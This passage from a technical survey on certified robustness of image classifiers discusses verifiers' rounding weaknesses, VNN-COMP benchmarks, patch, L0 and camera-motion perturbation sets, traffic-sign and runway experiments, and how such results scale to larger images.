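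They then tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including versions of CROWN and DeepPoly, on these networks. All ten missed the trap based on precision and the hardest of the three traps based on the order of addition. Missing the precision trap is a practical weakness, while missing the other is a theoretical one, because it did not go off in any of the eight computing environments they tried.

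These networks were deliberately built to exploit rounding, so the experiment does not suggest that ordinary certificates are often wrong. In an ordinary network, rounding changes the scores very slightly, which matters only when a margin is almost zero. A verifier could guard against most such cases by requiring each margin bound to exceed a small positive number, but this would not protect against networks built like these. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should instead model the exact precision and order of operations of the deployed system.

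Vote counting doesn't require bounds on neurons, but it still relies on the base network giving the same label whenever it receives the same copy. If the batch size changes the order in which numbers are added, a copy whose two highest scores are nearly equal could get a different label.

Rounding has affected VNN-COMP results. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that some adversarial inputs made a network fail on one machine but not on another. They scored the contest twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of wrong or unsupported answers rose from 2 to 20 for one tool and from 0 to 19 for another, and two tools swapped places in the ranking.

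Ladner and colleagues changed the rules for 2026. An adversarial input must now lie exactly within the permitted set. If the network's output misses the required threshold by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the input does not count as evidence against another tool's proof.

### Does VNN-COMP cover these attacks?

None of the benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues describe uses the L0 ball or the rotation of a flat image. The contest of 2026 reused the three that come closest:

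- **VGGNet16** allows changes to anything from one pixel of an ImageNet photograph to all of them. The organisers of the benchmark picked the pixels at random in advance, so each case is a box. An L0 attacker could choose the pixels.
- **MetaRoom** involves a camera that moves or turns in a room, by as little as 0.00025°. The verifier receives a separate interval for each pixel, so the benchmark does not test how well a tool describes the rotation itself.
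- **Dist Shift** uses slanted MNIST digits. A second neural network generates them, in place of a geometric formula.

The answer is less clear for patches. The CCTSDB-YOLO benchmark has only two free inputs, which could be a patch's row and column, but Kaulen and colleagues had not received a description of the benchmark when they published their report.

Ranking high in the contest is therefore little evidence of how well a tool handles few-pixel changes or rotations. The contest's file format accepts unions of boxes, so it could already support a patch benchmark. A 5 × 5 patch on MNIST needs 576 boxes, but the L0 ball at t = 5 would need 2.4 trillion. Rotation could be added as an extra layer in front of the network, which is how Cohen and colleagues built Super-DeepG into auto_LiRPA, the library the winning tool is based on.

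## How well the three perturbation sets match physical attacks

A certificate protects against a real attacker only if every image the attacker can produce lies inside the perturbation set. Researchers disagree about how well patches, few-pixel changes and rotations meet this condition, and about whether results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 hold for larger images.

### Are patches and rotations more realistic than faint noise?

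Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found no compelling example. They also point out that shifting an image by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is usually a large change in any Lp norm. Both points favour patches and rotations over faint noise. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) similarly justifies the patch threat model because attackers can carry out patch attacks physically. *Position* adds that Lp certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and translations.

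But Gilmer and colleagues' argument also counts against patches. Designing a sticker that fools a network takes effort and expertise, while anyone can put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down, and a patch certificate doesn't help if the sign is missing. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, and Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a classifier should give up accuracy on ordinary signs to resist tiny changes.

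*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) replies that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and that certificates end the cycle of new attacks and new defences. This reasoning applies to patches too, because a classifier that a small sticker can fool is unsafe even if easier attacks exist. The objection about accuracy is stronger for some methods than for others. On CIFAR-10, interval training against 5 × 5 patches lowered clean accuracy by 41 percentage points, while PatchCleanser barely changed it.

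### What a printed sticker does to the pixels

*AdvScene* (2026) explains that a physical patch has to remain effective despite printing, camera noise, and changes in viewpoint, distance and light. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, but the same patches lowered it only to 0.90 when printed. On average, 99.34% of a patch's pixels differed after printing.

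Printing errors weaken a patch attack, but the certificate still holds because it allows any colours inside the patch. The patch's shape and size matter more. A square sticker turned by 45° needs an upright square 1.41 times as wide to contain it, so a certificate for 5 × 5 patches covers such a sticker only if it is at most about 3.5 pixels wide. The defender must also choose a maximum size in advance. On a 75 cm sign that fills a 32-pixel-wide image, five pixels correspond to about 12 cm. A patch certificate also does not cover changes the sticker might cause elsewhere in the image, for example by altering the camera's automatic exposure.

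A defence can certify against other patch shapes with little loss of certified accuracy. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tested a masking defence called HiCert on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with patches covering 1% of the image in total. Certified accuracy was less than 2% lower for a rectangle of any proportions than for a single square, and less than 4% lower for two squares.

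*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) models a sunbeam falling on a stop sign. Pixels inside an irregular triangle may become brighter but not darker, and the triangle stays in one place, so the perturbation set is a single box. The method aims to prove that the classifier is correct on 90% of the box's volume. This is weaker than a certificate, because an attacker could choose an image from the remaining 10%.

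#### Stickers on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested attacks that hide traffic signs from four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack method, two worked reliably and 28 had no effect. The attackers did not know the cars' networks, whereas a certificate also covers attackers who do.

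The cars also keep a detected sign in memory, usually until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed whenever the car could detect it. If an attack worked independently in 90% of frames, it would succeed in ten consecutive frames only 35% of the time. One success is enough to make the car detect a false sign, so an attack that worked independently in 10% of frames would have a 65% chance of succeeding over ten frames. Certified accuracy on single images may therefore understate protection against hidden signs and overstate it against false ones.

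### Camera motion over a flat scene

Durand and colleagues study six kinds of camera movement: three rotations and three translations. Only roll, which turns the camera about its viewing direction, produces exactly the in-plane image rotation that DeepG and Super-DeepG handle. Yaw turns the camera left or right, and pitch turns it up or down.

Their method assumes that the scene is flat, nothing blocks the view and the lens distortion is known. A homography, which is a 3 × 3 matrix, then relates any two views:

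H = K(R − tnᵀ/d)K⁻¹.

K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R and t describe its rotation and translation, and n and d give the direction and distance of the flat surface. A point (u₀, v₀) in the original image moves to the column

u = (H₁₁u₀ + H₁₂v₀ + H₁₃) / (H₃₁u₀ + H₃₂v₀ + H₃₃).

The formula for the row has the second row of H in the numerator and the same denominator. Dividing by this denominator produces perspective, which makes distant objects look smaller. For an in-plane rotation, the denominator is always 1.

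Yaw has a simpler formula because the camera stays in one place. If f is the focal length in pixels, a pixel a columns to the right of the centre takes its value from the column

a₀ = f tan(ψ + arctan(a/f))

after a yaw of ψ. As with rotation, the perturbation set is a curve with one image for each angle. Durand and colleagues enclose it with Batten and colleagues' piecewise-linear bounds and pass these to VENUS. In the Lipschitz search that makes the bounds sound, the limit on the slope must include the slope of the bounding line itself, a term missing from their code until a correction in April 2026.

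#### Results for six motions

The table shows the share of verified cases in a test on 100 images from each dataset. The traffic signs come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). None of the networks was trained with a verifier to resist camera motion.

| Camera motion | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0° to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0° to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
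| Yaw, 0° to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Roll results are therefore a poor guide to pitch and yaw, partly because pitching or yawing the camera also shifts the whole picture. The angles that Durand and colleagues report suggest a focal length of roughly 43 pixels on MNIST. At that focal length, a 5° yaw moves the centre of the image by 3.8 pixels, or 13% of the image's width, while a 5° roll doesn't move it.

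On MNIST, the share of verified images fell steadily as the range of yaw angles grew.

| Maximum yaw | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A failed proof does not show that a real camera movement would change a network's answer, although Durand and colleagues describe such failures as evidence that the networks are vulnerable. Splitting the range, which they call the usual remedy, might verify many more images. But any proof for 0° to 10° must also cover 0° to 1°, so the share could rise above 76% only if splitting also verified more images within the first degree.

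The results for traffic signs are also inconclusive. VENUS timed out on 178 of the 600 cases, and loose bounds may have caused some of the other failures.

#### The edge of the image

Durand and colleagues compared five ways to fill the parts of the new view that lie outside the original image, using yaw on CIFAR-10.

| Maximum yaw | Black | Grey | Repeat the edge pixels | Mirror the image | Continue from the opposite edge |
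|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5° | 34% | 33% | 42% | 42% | 35% |
| 5° | 7% | 7% | 8% | 9% | 7% |

Repeating or mirroring the image avoids a sharp artificial border and raises the share by eight percentage points at 2.5°. It makes almost no difference at 5°, so black borders explain little of the low result at that angle. Mirroring did not improve the traffic-sign results either. None of these options shows what a real camera would capture beyond the edge of the image.

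#### The runway classifier

Durand and colleagues also trained a network to detect whether a runway is visible, which could help a pilot decide whether to continue a landing. They certified 16% of the test images for camera movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. They had trained the network with random rotations and changes of perspective, but without any method designed to make it robust.

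These percentages cover only images that the network classified correctly. Durand and colleagues also shrank every image to 32 × 32 pixels so that the verifier could handle the network, and left out images with a runway of 1 to 25 pixels. The test therefore excluded many of the hardest cases, but it still produced very few certificates.

The 16% is hard to interpret because the effect of a 10 cm movement depends on the camera's height. According to the homography formulas, moving the camera 10 cm sideways shifts any part of a 32 × 32 image by at most about 0.03 pixels at a height of 50 m, but by up to 1.6 pixels at 1 m. The figure is informative about a landing aircraft only if the test used a realistic height. The rotation result doesn't have this problem because the effect of turning the camera doesn't depend on height.

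### Patches on traffic signs

PatchCleanser, which hides parts of the image with one and then two masks, does well on CIFAR-10 but initially failed on traffic signs. Saxena and Verma tested it on 2,000 GTSRB images with a square patch covering 2.4% of each image. They used a small convolutional network on 32 × 32 images and a larger pretrained network, ResNet-50, on 128 × 128 images.

Covering every patch position took 36 masks, each almost twice as wide as the patch. The normally trained small network had an error rate of about 3% with a mask near the border. With any of the four central masks, the rate rose to 50–59%, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once the digits are hidden. None of the 651 speed-limit images received a certificate.

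Saxena and Verma then trained both networks on images with two masks, choosing central masks more often. The defence stayed the same, so its proof still applied. The last column of the table gives accuracy under digital patches, and all three accuracy columns show results with the defence applied.

| Network | Training | Clean | Certified | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | normal | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
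| Small convolutional | masked images | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | masked images | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

PatchCleanser certified 78.8% of CIFAR-10 images with a similar network and patches of the same relative size. Its network was trained on partly hidden images, so the fair comparison is with the 60.0% certified here after such training, not the 4.8% certified without it. The training narrows the gap from 74.0 to 18.8 percentage points, which is still large.

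The attacks test the defence only weakly. Saxena and Verma designed each patch to fool the undefended network at one random position, so a patch aimed at the defence could do more damage. They trained each network once with each method and used only digital patches. The certificates cover any content in the square, but they did not test whether photographs of real stickers satisfy the certificates' other assumptions.

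### What few-pixel certificates are good for

Few physical attackers would change isolated pixels all over an image. L0 certificates are still useful because they cover stickers of any shape and number. For example, a certificate for 25 pixels covers a line 25 pixels long or three separate 2 × 4-pixel stickers.

L0 certificates cover changed pixels anywhere in the image, and this flexibility lowers certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, feature partition aggregation reaches 41.0% certified accuracy against changes to any 25 pixels, about half of what PatchCleanser reaches against one 5 × 5 square. A patch certificate is better for a defender who expects a single compact sticker, while an L0 certificate suits one who cannot predict the shape or number of stickers.

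Complete verifiers' proofs cover changes to at most six pixels, so the only stickers they cover are very small ones. The proofs can also cover a few defective pixels in a camera sensor, which need not be adjacent. Outside image classification, Gilmer and colleagues cite work on spam detection as an example where an L0 limit is realistically justified.

### From small images to photographs

A fixed number of pixels covers a smaller share of a larger image. Levine and Feizi report that randomised ablation has a median certificate of 8 pixels on MNIST, which is 1% of the image, and 16 pixels on ImageNet, which is 0.03% of a 224 × 224 photograph. If a 75 cm sign fills that photograph, 16 pixels in a 4 × 4 square correspond to a sticker about 1.3 cm wide.

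Patch and rotation methods carry over better because their limits are set as a share of the image or as an angle. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet photographs against patches covering 2% of the image. The next table compares this result with the one for CIFAR-10 and adds TSS's results for rotations of up to 30°. Each middle cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

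| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Certified share of correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 98.7% / 89.1% | 83.9% / 62.1% | 90% and 74% |
| TSS | 82.6% / 63.6% | 46.2% / 30.4% | 77% and 66% |

Both methods certify fewer ImageNet images than CIFAR-10 images, partly because they classify fewer of them correctly. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of image size, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, and because PatchCleanser enlarged its CIFAR-10 images to the same size as its ImageNet ones.

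*PatchCleanser* enlarges the images with bicubic interpolation, which spreads each original pixel over a wider area. Scaling alone would make a 5 × 5 patch 35 pixels wide, but if the attacker adds the patch before the enlargement, it can affect a region up to 56 pixels wide. A certificate for a 35-pixel-wide patch in the enlarged image does not cover this attack.

*Position* argues that the standard datasets are too limited in content for results on them to transfer reliably to other uses. The traffic-sign study supports this concern, since the small symbols that distinguish the signs caused the difficulty in both 32 × 32 and 128 × 128 images.

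### What evidence would settle the question

Researchers could isolate the effect of image size by shrinking one set of photographs to several sizes, from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224. They would train the same kind of classifier at each size and test each one against patches covering the same share of the image and rotations by the same angle. Repeating the test on signs, runways and everyday objects would show how much the content matters.

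Researchers need photographs to test the perturbation sets. With a fixed camera, they could photograph a sign with and without a sticker and check whether all the changed pixels fit inside the certified patch. They could also move the camera by measured amounts and check whether the new photographs stay within the verifier's pixel bounds. If the classifier has a certificate for the original photograph but misclassifies the attacked one, the attacked photograph must lie outside the perturbation set, provided the proof and software are correct.

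*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) shows that such tests are practical. It used 30 printed patches and 540 photographs taken in varied lighting and from different distances and angles. Defences that worked on digital patches generally worked on printed ones too, although one defence often misidentified people as patches. The study did not test certificates.

Tests of physical attacks need samples large enough to support a conclusion. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) found a success rate of 12.1% for simulated patches and an upper bound of 13.3% for printed ones, but concluded that the physical sample was too small to show whether the two differ. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacked photographs defeat a certificate, researchers would need about 300 independent trials without a failure.

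Some changes, such as fog or snow, have no simple formula. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) use a second neural network that learns from data how such changes alter an image. They place it in front of the classifier and verify the two together over a range of inputs to the second network. They used this method for fog and brightness on CIFAR-10. The guarantee covers real changes only to the extent that the second network models them accurately, so that network would need the same comparison with real photographs.
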